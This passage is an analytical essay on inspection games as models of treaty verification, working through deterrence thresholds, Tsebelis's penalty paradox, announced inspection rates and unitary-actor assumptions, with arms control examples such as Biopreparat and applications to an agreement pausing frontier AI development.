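# The limits of inspection games as models of states and AI developers

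## What an inspection game is and what it assumes

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a situation in which one side, the inspector, checks whether another side, the inspected party, keeps a rule. The inspector decides whether or how often to inspect, and the inspected party decides whether to comply. The rule may come from a treaty, a law or a contract, and the inspected party may be a state, a company or the operator of a single plant. The model assumes that the inspector lacks the means to check everything and that the inspected party plans any violation with the inspector in mind. A manufacturer looking for faulty parts also takes samples, but *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) excludes this kind of quality control from its definition because nobody places the faults to avoid detection.

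Analysts built the first inspection games in the early 1960s to model inspections under a nuclear test ban. They have since applied them to nuclear safeguards, chemical disarmament, tax audits, fare dodging, pollution and now artificial intelligence. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) between two rival powers, either of which could secretly break it. Gan takes as given how much each country values the possible outcomes.

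Inspection games belong to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. In a game about tram fares it can be an amount of money, but in arms control one number has to cover military advantage, political consequences and reputation.

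### The two-by-two game

The simplest inspection game has one inspector, one inspected party, one site and one period, such as a month. The inspector either visits or stays away, and the inspected party either complies or violates. Neither knows the other's choice when making its own.

The inspected party's payoff from complying is zero, the baseline. It gains G from a violation that goes undetected and loses L from one that the inspector finds and punishes. The detection probability, d, is the probability that a visit finds a violation that is there. Each visit costs the inspector c, and catching a violation is worth B more to the inspector than missing it. Suppose that G = 4, L = 6, d = 0.8, c = 1 and B = 10.

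A violator who receives a visit keeps the gain with probability 1 − d and suffers the loss with probability d. On average that comes to (1 − d)G − dL, or 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −4. The four outcomes then look like this:

| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspected party: 0. Inspector: −c = −1 | Inspected party: (1 − d)G − dL = −4. Inspector: dB − c = 7 |
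| Inspector stays away | Inspected party: 0. Inspector: 0 | Inspected party: G = 4. Inspector: 0 |

The inspector's payoff in the bottom right-hand cell is zero, even though a missed violation harms the inspector's cause. The violation does the same basic harm whether or not the inspector visits, so that harm doesn't affect the decision to visit and is left out of the payoffs. B covers only the difference made by catching the violation.

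No cell of the table is stable. If the inspected party complies, the inspector saves money by staying away. If the inspector stays away, the inspected party does better to violate. If the inspected party violates, the inspector prefers to visit, and if the inspector visits, the inspected party prefers to comply. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives the general solution for two-by-two games in which preferences run in a circle like this one. Both sides randomise, and only one pair of probabilities is stable. This pair, called a mixed equilibrium, consists of an inspection probability and a violation probability at which neither side gains by changing its own.

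The inspection probability, or visit rate, p, follows from the inspected party's payoffs. A violation comes to light only if the inspector visits and the visit succeeds, which happens with probability pd. So violating pays, on average,

(1 − pd)G − pdL = G − pd(G + L).

Complying pays zero. Violation stops being worthwhile when the expression on the right falls to zero, and solving for p gives

p = G / (d(G + L)).

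This is the deterrence threshold, the lowest visit rate at which the inspected party no longer gains from a violation. With the numbers above, it is 4 / (0.8 × 10) = 0.5, or one visit every two months on average, on dates the inspected party cannot predict.

The violation probability, q, follows from the inspector's payoffs. A visit costs c for certain and brings in B only if there is a violation and the visit finds it, so its average return is qdB − c. Staying away returns zero. The two are equal when

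q = c / (dB),

which is 1 / (0.8 × 10) = 0.125, one month in eight. If the inspected party violated more often than that, every visit would more than pay for itself and the inspector would come every month. If the inspector visited less than half the time, violating would beat complying and the inspected party would violate every month.

A probability of violating can represent the share of sites where violations occur, rather than a random choice by a government. Suppose an inspector makes 500 visits across 1,000 sites in one month. Operators violate at 125 sites, and the inspector visits about half of those. The visits expose 50 violations, and the other 75 go undetected. The inspector gains 500 from the 50 detections and loses 500 by making the visits. The operators gain 300 from the 75 undetected violations and lose 300 from the 50 detected ones. The inspector therefore does as well by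 inspecting as by not inspecting, and the operators do as well by violating as by complying, so neither side has a reason to change its behavior.

Deterrence is a stricter aim than equilibrium. An inspector deters when the inspected party complies because violating would, on average, lose it more than it gains. This requires a visit rate above 0.5, and the inspected party must believe that the rate is that high. An inspector can try to achieve this with an announced inspection rate, which it publishes in advance and must then keep. The overall chance that a violation is detected, pd, must exceed G / (G + L), which is 0.4 in the example. Visiting half the time with a detection probability of 0.8 gives a pd of exactly 0.4, as does visiting 80 per cent of the time with a detection probability of 0.5. If d is below 0.4, the threshold for the visit rate is above 1, so violation remains profitable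 even with a visit every month.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state under an arms control treaty. He leaves out the cost of inspection and finds that the state complies if its chance of escaping detection is smaller than 1 / (1 + G/L), which is 0.6 with the numbers above. This threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

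The same article includes a modest comparison with real figures, in which Avenhaus applies the game to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare if no inspector comes and pays the fine instead if one does. Inspectors always notice a missing ticket, so d is 1. The threshold is then the fare divided by the fine, and the share of fare dodgers is the cost of a check divided by the fine. Munich's actual checking rate came close to the first ratio. In equilibrium the fines should also cover the cost of the checks, but according to a 1997 newspaper report they covered about half. Avenhaus suggests that habitual dodgers recognise the inspectors before the inspectors reach them, and that the checks take too little account of when and how often people travel. Fare dodging suits the model about as well as any case could, because the stakes are money, the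 fine is published, and thousands of passengers make the same choice every day.

### From the test ban to AI agreements

The founding study of inspection games is *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In it, an inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or ground tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. Statisticians knew how to draw a sample from such a series, but Dresher worried that the other side could tamper with the series to make a violation harder to find.

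Dresher's model is a chain of two-by-two games. The inspector has a stock of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party, which can count the visits as they happen, can violate in at most one period. The shortest interesting case has two periods and one visit. Suppose the inspector wins 1 by catching a violation and loses 1 by missing it. Visiting in the first period leaves the second unguarded, so the inspector does better to wait more often than not. Von Stengel's formula for Dresher's game gives a probability of one third for visiting in the first period and two thirds for waiting. If the inspected party violates at once, the inspector loses one third on average (a one-in-three chance of winning 1 against a two-in-three chance of losing 1). The inspector loses the same amount on average if the inspected party waits and violates only if the visit has been used,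 so neither plan is better for the inspected party.

Dresher treated the contest as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins the other loses. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped that assumption and let the inspector announce its inspection probabilities beforehand. Dropping the zero-sum assumption matters for treaties, because a discovered violation may leave both sides worse off than compliance would have.

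*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the work that followed into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, modellers studied the test ban and paid more attention to strategy than to measurement error. The second phase began with the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, relies on material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the recorded quantity of material with the quantity in the store and ask whether measurement error could explain the gap. Modellers therefore had to combine game theory with statistics. The third phase began around 1985, with the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons. Many observers thought the non-proliferation system had failed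 in Iraq and North Korea, which gave modellers a further reason to study the connection between the politics and the techniques of verification.

By then researchers were also using the method outside arms control. *Inspection games*, a 2002 survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, presents Dresher's model as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

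### Technical and political parameters

The two formulas contain parameters whose values people learn in very different ways. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish technical parameters, such as detection probabilities and the number of inspections, from political parameters, which represent what the players gain and lose.

Their example of a store for spent nuclear fuel shows how well an inspectorate can estimate the technical kind. Inspectors take about five minutes to check each seal. If the store has 100 seals and the operator has broken one, an inspector who checks 50 at random needs 4 hours and 10 minutes and has an even chance of finding it. Checking 84 takes seven hours and raises the chance to about five in six. By the same arithmetic, the detection probability of 0.8 in the worked example would require checking 80 seals, which takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. An inspectorate can check these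 figures by timing the work and testing its staff, and correct them if needed.

G and L are hard to estimate, because no government publishes what a secret weapons programme would be worth to it or how much it would mind the sanctions. In many applications, Avenhaus and Krieger write, such values can be estimated "only very roughly or not at all". They and many of their predecessors therefore assume that the violation will happen and ask only how soon, or how probably, the inspector will detect it. The inspected party then wants detection to come late and the inspector wants it to come early, so the game becomes zero-sum and G and L drop out. For some of these games, Avenhaus and Krieger even find a payoff-free schedule, a way of spreading visits that stays optimal whatever the gains and losses are. But these games cover only detection, so a modeller who wants to know whether the visits deter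 anybody has to put G and L back in.

The IAEA ran into this difficulty in practice. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that setting a target for the overall detection probability for a single state amounts to assuming a ratio of gain to loss. A target of 0.4 corresponds to a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, but it would not deter a state whose gain is 6 and whose loss is 4, which requires a target of 0.6. A single target therefore cannot suit states with different incentives. Administrators at the agency tried to use one anyway, and the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

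William Ruckle, a mathematician who had held a fellowship at the US arms control agency, wrote in *Inspection in Arms Control* (1992) that analysts brief negotiators on the estimated probability of detecting violations, and the negotiators then choose between proposals by intuition. He said they avoid game theory because it requires a figure for the value of cheating successfully and another for the harm of getting caught. Such figures are either hypothetical or expensive to work out, they change with the political and military situation, and an opponent can attack them more easily than almost anything else in a proposal. Ruckle still wanted to keep the models, but he advised their builders to use such values sparingly and to study a range of them instead of a single one.

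### The assumptions

Arms control officials and political scientists have also long objected that analysts always suppose a state might cheat on an agreement it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show compliance is an equilibrium without working out what a violation would bring. Avenhaus and Krieger add, borrowing from an earlier writer on safeguards, that airport staff screen every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. The reply is sound, but it only justifies including a violation in the calculation, not choosing any particular value of G or L.

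In *Inspector Leadership*, a late chapter of their book on verification, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) question whether the zero-sum model behind the preceding chapters is justified. Both sides want to avoid false alarms, so their interests cannot be wholly opposed. Inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, which ought to influence what an inspector does, yet the model takes the violation for granted. Avenhaus and Canty also ask whether anyone can quantify deterrence. They propose a broader class of games, in which each side has separate payoffs and the inspector announces its strategy, and they report that the earlier results still hold. That settles the mathematical part of the doubt. However, the broader games need more political parameters than the zero-sum ones did, and mathematics cannot answer the chapter's question about real conflicts, "with all their ambiguity and complication".

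Inspection games have modest support from practice at best. Avenhaus and Krieger write that serious applications of game theory are rare and that inspections are among the exceptions. But they know of no published case in which a customs service has used any of the many models of smuggling. Even at the IAEA, the source of most of the problems they study, member states negotiate the frequency of visits and provide a budget to match, rather than calculating the frequency from a threshold.

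Avenhaus and Krieger also complain that authors in the field often leave their assumptions unstated, which makes it hard for a practitioner to judge whether a model fits. For one family of games they write out eleven. The list includes exactly two players, no binding agreements between them, and a game that ends at the moment of detection. The formula p = G / (d(G + L)) is much simpler than those games, and five assumptions carry most of its weight:

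- Each side is a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. A whole state or company has one G and one L.
- A violation is a plain matter of fact. The inspected party either breaks the rule or keeps it, and a visit to a compliant site never produces a false alarm, a finding of violation against a party that complied.
- The inspector knows the gain and the loss well enough to compute the threshold, and both values are finite.
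- Punishment is certain once the inspector has found a violation. Nobody disputes the finding, bargains over the penalty or decides to let the matter rest.
- The response still helps when it comes. Detection replaces the gain with the loss, however long the violation has been under way, and the violator keeps nothing of what it has won in the meantime.

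## Whether harsher penalties mean fewer violations

In the mixed equilibrium, a heavier penalty makes the inspector visit less often and leaves the probability of a violation unchanged. The violation probability, q = c / (dB), depends only on the cost of a visit (c), the chance that the visit succeeds (d) and the value to the inspector of catching a violation (B). The penalty raises the inspected party's loss, L, which appears only in the visit rate, p = G / (d(G + L)). If L rises from 6 to 16 in the running example, the visit rate falls from 0.5 to 4 / (0.8 × 20) = 0.25, and the violation probability stays at 0.125.

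### Tsebelis's argument

The political scientist Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, built a general criticism of penalties on this result. His main example is a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed. The argument starts from four premises. Drivers prefer to speed if no police are about, and to keep to the limit if the police are out. The police prefer to enforce the limit if drivers are breaking it, but because enforcement is costly, they prefer not to if drivers are keeping to it.

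A driver's chance of meeting the police depends on how much speeding there is, because the police respond to it. An analyst who treats that chance as fixed, like the chance of rain, will conclude that a higher fine must reduce speeding. Tsebelis calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

In the running example, raising L to 16 while the visit rate is still 0.5 makes the average return from a violation 4 − 0.4 × 20 = −4, so operators stop violating. The inspector then cuts visits, because they cost 1 each and find nothing. Once the visit rate drops below 0.25, the average return from a violation is positive again, so operators resume violating and visits become worthwhile again. Neither side can gain by changing only when the visit rate is 0.25 and the violation probability is 0.125.

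The inspector now makes 250 visits a month, down from 500, across 1,000 sites. Operators still violate at 125 sites, but the inspector detects only 25 of these violations, down from 50. The number that go undetected rises from 75 to 100.

Rewards for good behaviour have the same effect. If operators receive 1 for complying and L is 6, the visit rate falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and violations again do not change. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) therefore contrasts his approach with those of economists who want heavier penalties and people who hope to reduce crime by improving social conditions. He recommends changing the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring. Halving the cost of a visit, from 1 to 0.5, halves the violation probability to 0.0625 and leaves the visit rate at 0.5. He still sees a use for penalties, since an organisation that raises them can monitor its staff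 less often.

Tsebelis extends the argument to regulated industries and to economic sanctions between countries. It fits regulated industries well but sanctions less well. In his account of sanctions, the target country moves first and the other country then decides whether to punish it. But if the second country can see a violation and prefers to punish it, it has no reason to randomise, and the target should comply. The paradox arises only if the inspector must decide whether to inspect before knowing whether there is a violation.

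His empirical support is indirect. He cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that punishment deters crime. That finding is compatible with his model, but we would also expect it if penalties had a modest effect that was hard to measure.

### Objections

*Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) contains two early criticisms of the model. Bianco argued that it should be a repeated game, and Ordeshook objected to how Tsebelis modelled the police. In a repeated game, an inspector who will face the same operators again may have a reason to visit compliant sites now, so that operators keep expecting visits. The premise that the inspector prefers to stay away from compliant sites would then be false.

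Critics have also objected that the model is too simple, because it has only one offence and each side knows the other's payoffs. Tsebelis partly anticipated this in 1989, arguing that if each side knows only its own payoffs, behaviour still approaches the mixed equilibrium as the uncertainty shrinks towards zero. For a choice between several offences, he concluded that a change in penalties either leaves the offender's mixture unchanged or leads the offender to mix different offences. The second possibility is an exception, since a state that faces a heavier penalty for one kind of breach may switch to a less serious one. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) later presented one model with incomplete information on both sides and another with multiple strategies, and reported the original result in both.

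Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, broke the payoffs into smaller components and used empirical studies to reconstruct the game. In his version, the severity of punishment may affect offending if the authority does not change its level of enforcement, though this effect is less certain than that of crime prevention programmes. Tsebelis's argument depends on the authority changing its level of enforcement, so the two disagree partly about how inspectors behave, and not only about how to write down the payoffs.

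*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (Chiarini and Marzano, 2016) raises a more damaging objection. Tsebelis changes the offender's payoff and holds the inspector's constant, but a heavier penalty often changes both. In the paper's tax game, the revenue agency collects the fine. The probability of evasion is the cost of a check divided by the sum of the tax and the fine, and the probability of a check is the tax divided by the same sum. If the tax is 100, a check costs 20 and the fine is 100, then 10 per cent of taxpayers evade and the agency checks half of all taxpayers. If the fine rises to 300, evasion falls to 5 per cent and checks fall to 25 per cent.

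The fare checks in Munich have the same structure, because the transport operator keeps the fines. If the inspector in the running example receives the whole increase in L, B rises from 10 to 20 and the violation probability falls to 1 / (0.8 × 20) = 0.0625.

This is a sound objection for fines, but most international penalties are not fines. Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, so a harsher response can reduce the inspecting side's gain from discovering a violation. If B fell from 10 to 5 for that reason, the violation probability would double to 0.25. Linking the payoffs could therefore make the paradox worse for arms control. A regulator that keeps the fines it imposes on AI companies would resemble the revenue agency, but one that must pay for long litigation and hand any fine to the treasury might not.

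Chiarini and Marzano also question whether anybody randomises. In a mixed equilibrium each side is indifferent between its options, so neither has a positive reason to choose the prescribed probabilities. They follow the game theorist John Harsanyi in attributing the probabilities to private information. Each taxpayer has some small consideration that the agency cannot see, such as a belief about the chances of a successful appeal, and that consideration settles the choice. The agency likewise knows its own costs better than taxpayers do. Each side acts deliberately, but its choice looks random from the outside. This is a more believable account of what a government does than a coin toss, but it does not by itself show that harsher penalties deter violations. As the private considerations shrink, behaviour converges on the same mixed equilibrium, which is why Tsebelis could cite a similar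 result to support his own view. Chiarini and Marzano's case that penalties work rests on the link between the payoffs, and they add that the state must be able to enforce the penalty.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that Tsebelis's main criticism of decision theory still held after the commentaries on it. That seems right. Anyone who raises a penalty should consider how the inspector will respond, even if the response isn't always the one Tsebelis predicted.

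### Laboratory experiments

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox at the University of Leipzig with 196 people, who made 5,880 decisions. Participants first earned money by answering quiz questions. Half then became inspectees, who could steal from each other, and half became inspectors. Each round, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors and assigned one inspector to each inspectee. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check and received 10 for exposing a theft.

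Participants played 15 rounds with a punishment of 6 points for an exposed theft and 15 rounds with a punishment of 25. Some sessions began with the low punishment and others with the high one, so that the order would not distort the comparison. In the mixed equilibrium, inspectors would check 83 per cent of the time under the low punishment and 20 per cent under the high one, and the theft rate would be 50 per cent under both.

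The higher punishment reduced inspections, but by less than the game-theoretic argument predicts. It also reduced thefts, and this effect was stronger. Under the high punishment there were more inspections and fewer thefts than in equilibrium, and under the low punishment there were fewer inspections and more thefts. To explain the gap, Rauhut and Junker simulated players who made random errors in learning about their opponents or in choosing what to do. They concluded that people make both kinds of error, and that punishment deters because of these errors. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same pattern and finds that people learn slowly in this game. It also had 196 participants, apparently the same ones, so the two articles should not count as independent confirmation.

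*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines with bonuses in an experimental inspection game. Workers chose between high and low effort, and an employer could pay to inspect them. Fines deterred low effort. *Bankers, beware*, a research briefing on the same work by the same team, reports that bonuses did not make people work harder, and that employers and workers together earned 19 per cent more with fines than with bonuses. Standard theory also predicts that fines will deter low effort in this game and that bonuses will encourage it. A fine that goes to the inspector makes catching a violation worth more, as in the tax game, while a bonus that the inspector must pay makes inspecting a compliant worker more expensive. The experiment is therefore better evidence about penalties that benefit the inspector than about Tsebelis's case.

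The Leipzig results bear more directly on Tsebelis's claim, but they do not refute it. He accepts that a heavier penalty reduces violations until the inspectors adjust, and 15 rounds may have been too few for slow learners. But an inspectorate that reviews its visit rate once a year would need 15 years to play as many rounds, and an arms control treaty or an agreement on AI could easily end before the inspectors had adjusted. The participants were also playing for tens of euros, so the experiments do not show how a government would behave with far more at stake and a staff to study the other side.

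### Announcing the visit rate

The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to a visit rate. Suppose it announces a rate of 0.51 and cannot go back on it. With L at 6, a violation then has an average payoff of 4 − 0.51 × 8 = −0.08, so the inspected party does better by complying. The visit rate is almost the same as in the mixed equilibrium, but the probability of a violation falls from 0.125 to zero.

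The inspector also gains from announcing the rate. Suppose its side loses 12 from a missed violation and 2 from a caught one, which keeps the difference, B, at 10. In the mixed equilibrium, the inspector's side loses an average of 0.125 × 12 = 1.5 per site per month, whether it visits or stays away. With the announced rate, its only loss is 0.51, from making the visits.

Harsher penalties now help the inspector. If L rises to 16, the inspector can get full compliance with about half the visits by announcing a rate just above 0.25. It could instead keep the rate at 0.51 and use the heavier penalty as a margin of safety, since the two together would deter an inspected party whose gain was as high as 10.

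Tsebelis considered a case in which the police choose a frequency first and the public responds. He concluded that the mixed equilibrium would still hold, because if the police enforced more often than it requires, violations would stop and the police would then want to cut back. This argument assumes that the police can cut back. Compliance lasts in Maschler's model because the inspector cannot. Andreozzi, whose work Chiarini and Marzano cite, also studied a version of Tsebelis's game in which the inspector commits to a frequency first.

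An announcement can achieve only so much when the inspector has a fixed number of visits. Von Stengel applies Maschler's idea to a game that allows more than one violation, and finds that the inspected party complies as long as the inspector has visits left. Dresher's game with two periods and one visit, in which each side can win or lose 1, shows what happens once the visits run out.

If the inspector makes its only visit in the first period with probability one third, the inspected party does equally well by violating immediately or by waiting to see whether the inspector comes. If the inspector announces a slightly higher probability, waiting becomes the better choice, because an immediate violation is riskier and the second period is more likely to go uninspected.

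Without an announcement, the inspected party violates in the first period with probability one third. Including violations after the inspector has used its visit, the total probability is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3, or five ninths. The announcement reduces this to about one third, but it cannot prevent violations after the visit has been used. A heavier penalty helps by letting the inspector save its visit for later. If the penalty for a detected violation is 4 instead of 1, the inspector needs to use its visit in the first period only one time in six, and the probability of a violation falls to about one in six.

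The problem gets worse over a longer period. With one visit to spread over 12 months and the original stakes, von Stengel's solution gives the visit a 1/13 probability of falling in each of the first 11 months and a 2/13 probability of falling in the last. The inspector therefore has about an 85 per cent chance of having no visit left for at least the final month, and an inspected party that keeps count knows when this has happened.

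### Binding an inspectorate with a yearly budget

A treaty that grants a fixed number of visits a year binds the inspectorate in one sense, but it also creates Dresher's problem every year. The inspectorate would do better to promise a probability of visiting each site than a number of visits. It could decide whether to visit each site by a separate random draw each month, so that the operator would learn nothing about April from a visit in March.

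But the number of visits then varies from year to year, so the inspectorate needs a reserve to keep its promise in a busy year. At a visit rate of 0.5, 1,000 sites require 6,000 visits a year on average, and a reserve of about 3 per cent would nearly always be enough. Five AI developers with one site each require 30 visits on average, and an equally reliable reserve would be about 12 visits, or 40 per cent. Because frontier AI has few developers, its regulator would need a larger reserve in proportion to its work.

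The inspected party must also be able to check that the inspectorate is keeping to its rate. The operator of a single site would expect six visits a year at a monthly rate of 0.5 and about five at 0.4, and chance can easily account for a difference of that size. Published totals for all sites would make a departure from the rate much easier to detect. The inspectorate could also deposit its random draws with a third party in advance and release each month's draws after the month had passed, which would keep the dates secret until then.

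Funding is the harder part, because an effective announced rate produces a long series of visits that find nothing, and whoever pays for them will be tempted to cut them. A national AI regulator would usually depend on a legislature for its budget, much as the IAEA depends on its member states. Such inspectorates can promise a visit rate only for as long as their funding lasts, which may be just a year. A rate written into the treaty or statute, with money set aside for several years, would be more credible, though states can amend treaties and legislatures can repeal laws. The inspected party therefore has to judge the intentions of the governments or legislators behind the inspectorate, who may disagree about whether the visits are worth the cost.

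## States and companies are not single players

Applying the threshold p = G / (d(G + L)) to a state or a company means treating the whole organisation as a unitary actor with one gain and one loss. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) describes such a government as having one set of goals, one set of perceived options and a single estimate of the consequences of each option. Raising the expected loss from an option makes such a government less likely to choose it, and deterrence by inspection depends on this effect.

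In a real organisation the step works only if whoever can order a violation also bears its cost. Suppose that this person receives a share a of the gain and bears a share b of the loss. The threshold becomes

p = aG / (d(aG + bL)).

If a and b are equal, they cancel and the threshold stays at 0.5 in the running example (G = 4, L = 6, d = 0.8). But suppose the director of a weapons laboratory receives the whole gain, in budget and standing, and bears a quarter of the loss, because sanctions fall mostly on the rest of the economy. The visit rate needed to deter the director is then 4 / (0.8 × 5.5), or about 0.91. If the director bears less than a sixth of the loss, even a visit every month is not enough. By contrast, a manager who would receive a quarter of the gain and bear the whole loss complies at any visit rate above 0.18.

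### Agencies and officials

Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, thought that most foreign policy analysts treated states as unitary actors without noticing. He compared this model with two others by applying all three to the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962.

In Allison's organisational model, a government is a loose alliance of agencies, each of which follows its own routines. Leaders can choose which routine to start but can seldom change one. His best example was the blockade. According to the public account, President Kennedy ordered the navy to move its line closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader more time to think, and he prevailed over the navy's protests. Allison compared this account with where and when an American crew boarded the first ship. He concluded that their destroyer must have come from the navy's original line, 500 miles out, and that the navy had not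 moved the line as ordered, though he admitted that what happened was "not entirely clear".

Routines change slowly, so the best forecast is that an agency will do next year roughly what it is doing now. Agencies also continue projects after the costs exceed the benefits. Allison applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence, arguing that the chance of an attack depends less on the balance of forces than on factors such as who can physically launch a missile and what the crews have practised. Similarly, a weapons programme already running when a treaty comes into force may continue for some time however often inspectors visit.

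In Allison's third model, bureaucratic politics, senior ministers, generals and advisers bargain over what the government does. Each has a different idea of the national interest and a different department to defend, and the result may be something none of them wanted. A modeller who assigns such a government a single G is describing a preference that perhaps no official holds.

Neither alternative is a finished theory. Allison said that his three accounts of the blockade served mainly to generate hypotheses. A later critique, *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that all three models "require substantial reformulation". The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the revised edition of Allison's book left some of the conceptual problems unresolved. Nobody can calculate a visit rate from the organisational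 model as it stands, but it is still useful for identifying where the unitary calculation is likely to fail.

### How often states choose to violate

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that states rarely break treaties on purpose. They think most violations happen because the text is ambiguous (which also makes a violation hard to define), because the state lacks the means to do what it promised, or because the required changes take longer than the treaty allows.

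Whether a government has the means to comply with a treaty depends on who has to change their behaviour. Any government can comply with the 1963 test ban, because it only has to refrain from exploding nuclear weapons in the prohibited places. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent is also a promise between governments, but the gas comes from power stations and cars. The government has to pass laws, write regulations, hire inspectors and persuade companies to obey, and it may try to do all this and still miss the target.

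Chayes and Chayes also use the organisational model to explain why states comply with treaties. Once a treaty is in force, following it becomes routine, and an official who proposes to break it has to persuade colleagues who would rather keep following it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and that they assume a tendency to comply because the assumption is useful. They cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations that found only 40 interesting cases where the country seriously considered whether to keep an inconvenient commitment.

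Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states' good record of compliance reflects the kind of treaties they sign. They compare it to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music. They call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently than they would have without it. Most treaties are shallow, so states gain little by breaking them and hardly any enforcement is needed.

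In their model of a tariff agreement, two countries agree to cut tariffs, and if one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. A two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, and beyond about 37 per cent even a permanent suspension does not deter cheating.

Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, as a deep treaty that went wrong. An Italian cruiser and a Japanese one each exceeded their announced size by about 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Misreading the treaty or being unable to build smaller ships would not explain excesses that large. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War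 count against their argument, because they required deep cuts and had no provisions for enforcement. But they suspect these cuts were less deep than they looked, because the Soviet political system that would have resisted them was disappearing.

The two sides are mostly describing different treaties, and an agreement to pause frontier AI development would combine the difficulties of both. It would be deep, since developers would have to give up work they are spending heavily on, so the temptation to cheat would be strong. It would also resemble the sulphur treaty more than the test ban, because governments would sign it but companies would have to carry it out.

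### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how a state that deliberately violates a treaty can divide the knowledge, the decision and the blame among different people. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its work on the weapons the convention bans. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical agency. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, describes more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. He says the participants included the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the KGB.

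Thousands of people therefore knew something about the Soviet biological weapons programme, but few knew much. The National Defense University, a US military institution, notes that even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions on biological weapons. According to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), a small group in the General Staff, the 15th Directorate, ran the military part of the programme, and a Military Industrial Commission oversaw every Soviet weapon from building the factory to the final product. The arms control researcher Raymond Zilinskas considers the military part larger and more important, and writes that it remains unknown to outsiders.

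The people who ran the programme had reasons of their own to continue it. In July 1989 Biopreparat's head, Yuri Kalinin, told a commission of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. An official's notes, reproduced by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011), record him comparing 2,000 dollars for conventional weapons with 800 for nuclear, 60 for chemical and 1 for biological.

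That October Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. His account led American and British leaders to confront Mikhail Gorbachev, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik*, an obituary by Wright (2001). Internal documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that Soviet officials decided to continue the concealment even then. The officials named include the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov. When Margaret Thatcher raised the matter in June 1990, Gorbachev replied, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction."

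The unitary model is therefore partly right about Biopreparat, because people at the top knew about the programme and chose to continue it. But the model gets the stakes wrong by treating them as shared. The programme had brought its managers budgets and careers for more than 15 years, while exposure would hurt a leadership that had inherited it and wanted better relations with the West. Even now, nobody can specify what the state stood to gain. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* lists the purpose of the weapons and their intended targets among the unanswered questions. The case also can't show how the programme would have responded to routine inspections, because the convention has no system for them.

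A leader who inherits a violation faces a different choice from one who is deciding whether to begin. In the basic model compliance is worth zero. For the heir, stopping openly means admitting to years of violation, at a cost D. Continuing pays, on average, G − pd(G + L), so the heir stops only if

pd > (G + D) / (G + L).

With D = 2, the necessary visit rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With D above 4, no visit rate is high enough at a detection probability of 0.8. The heir could try to close the programme quietly, but 40 sites are hard to shut unnoticed. A treaty can reduce D by letting members declare past activity without penalty when they join.

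### Divisions on the inspector's side

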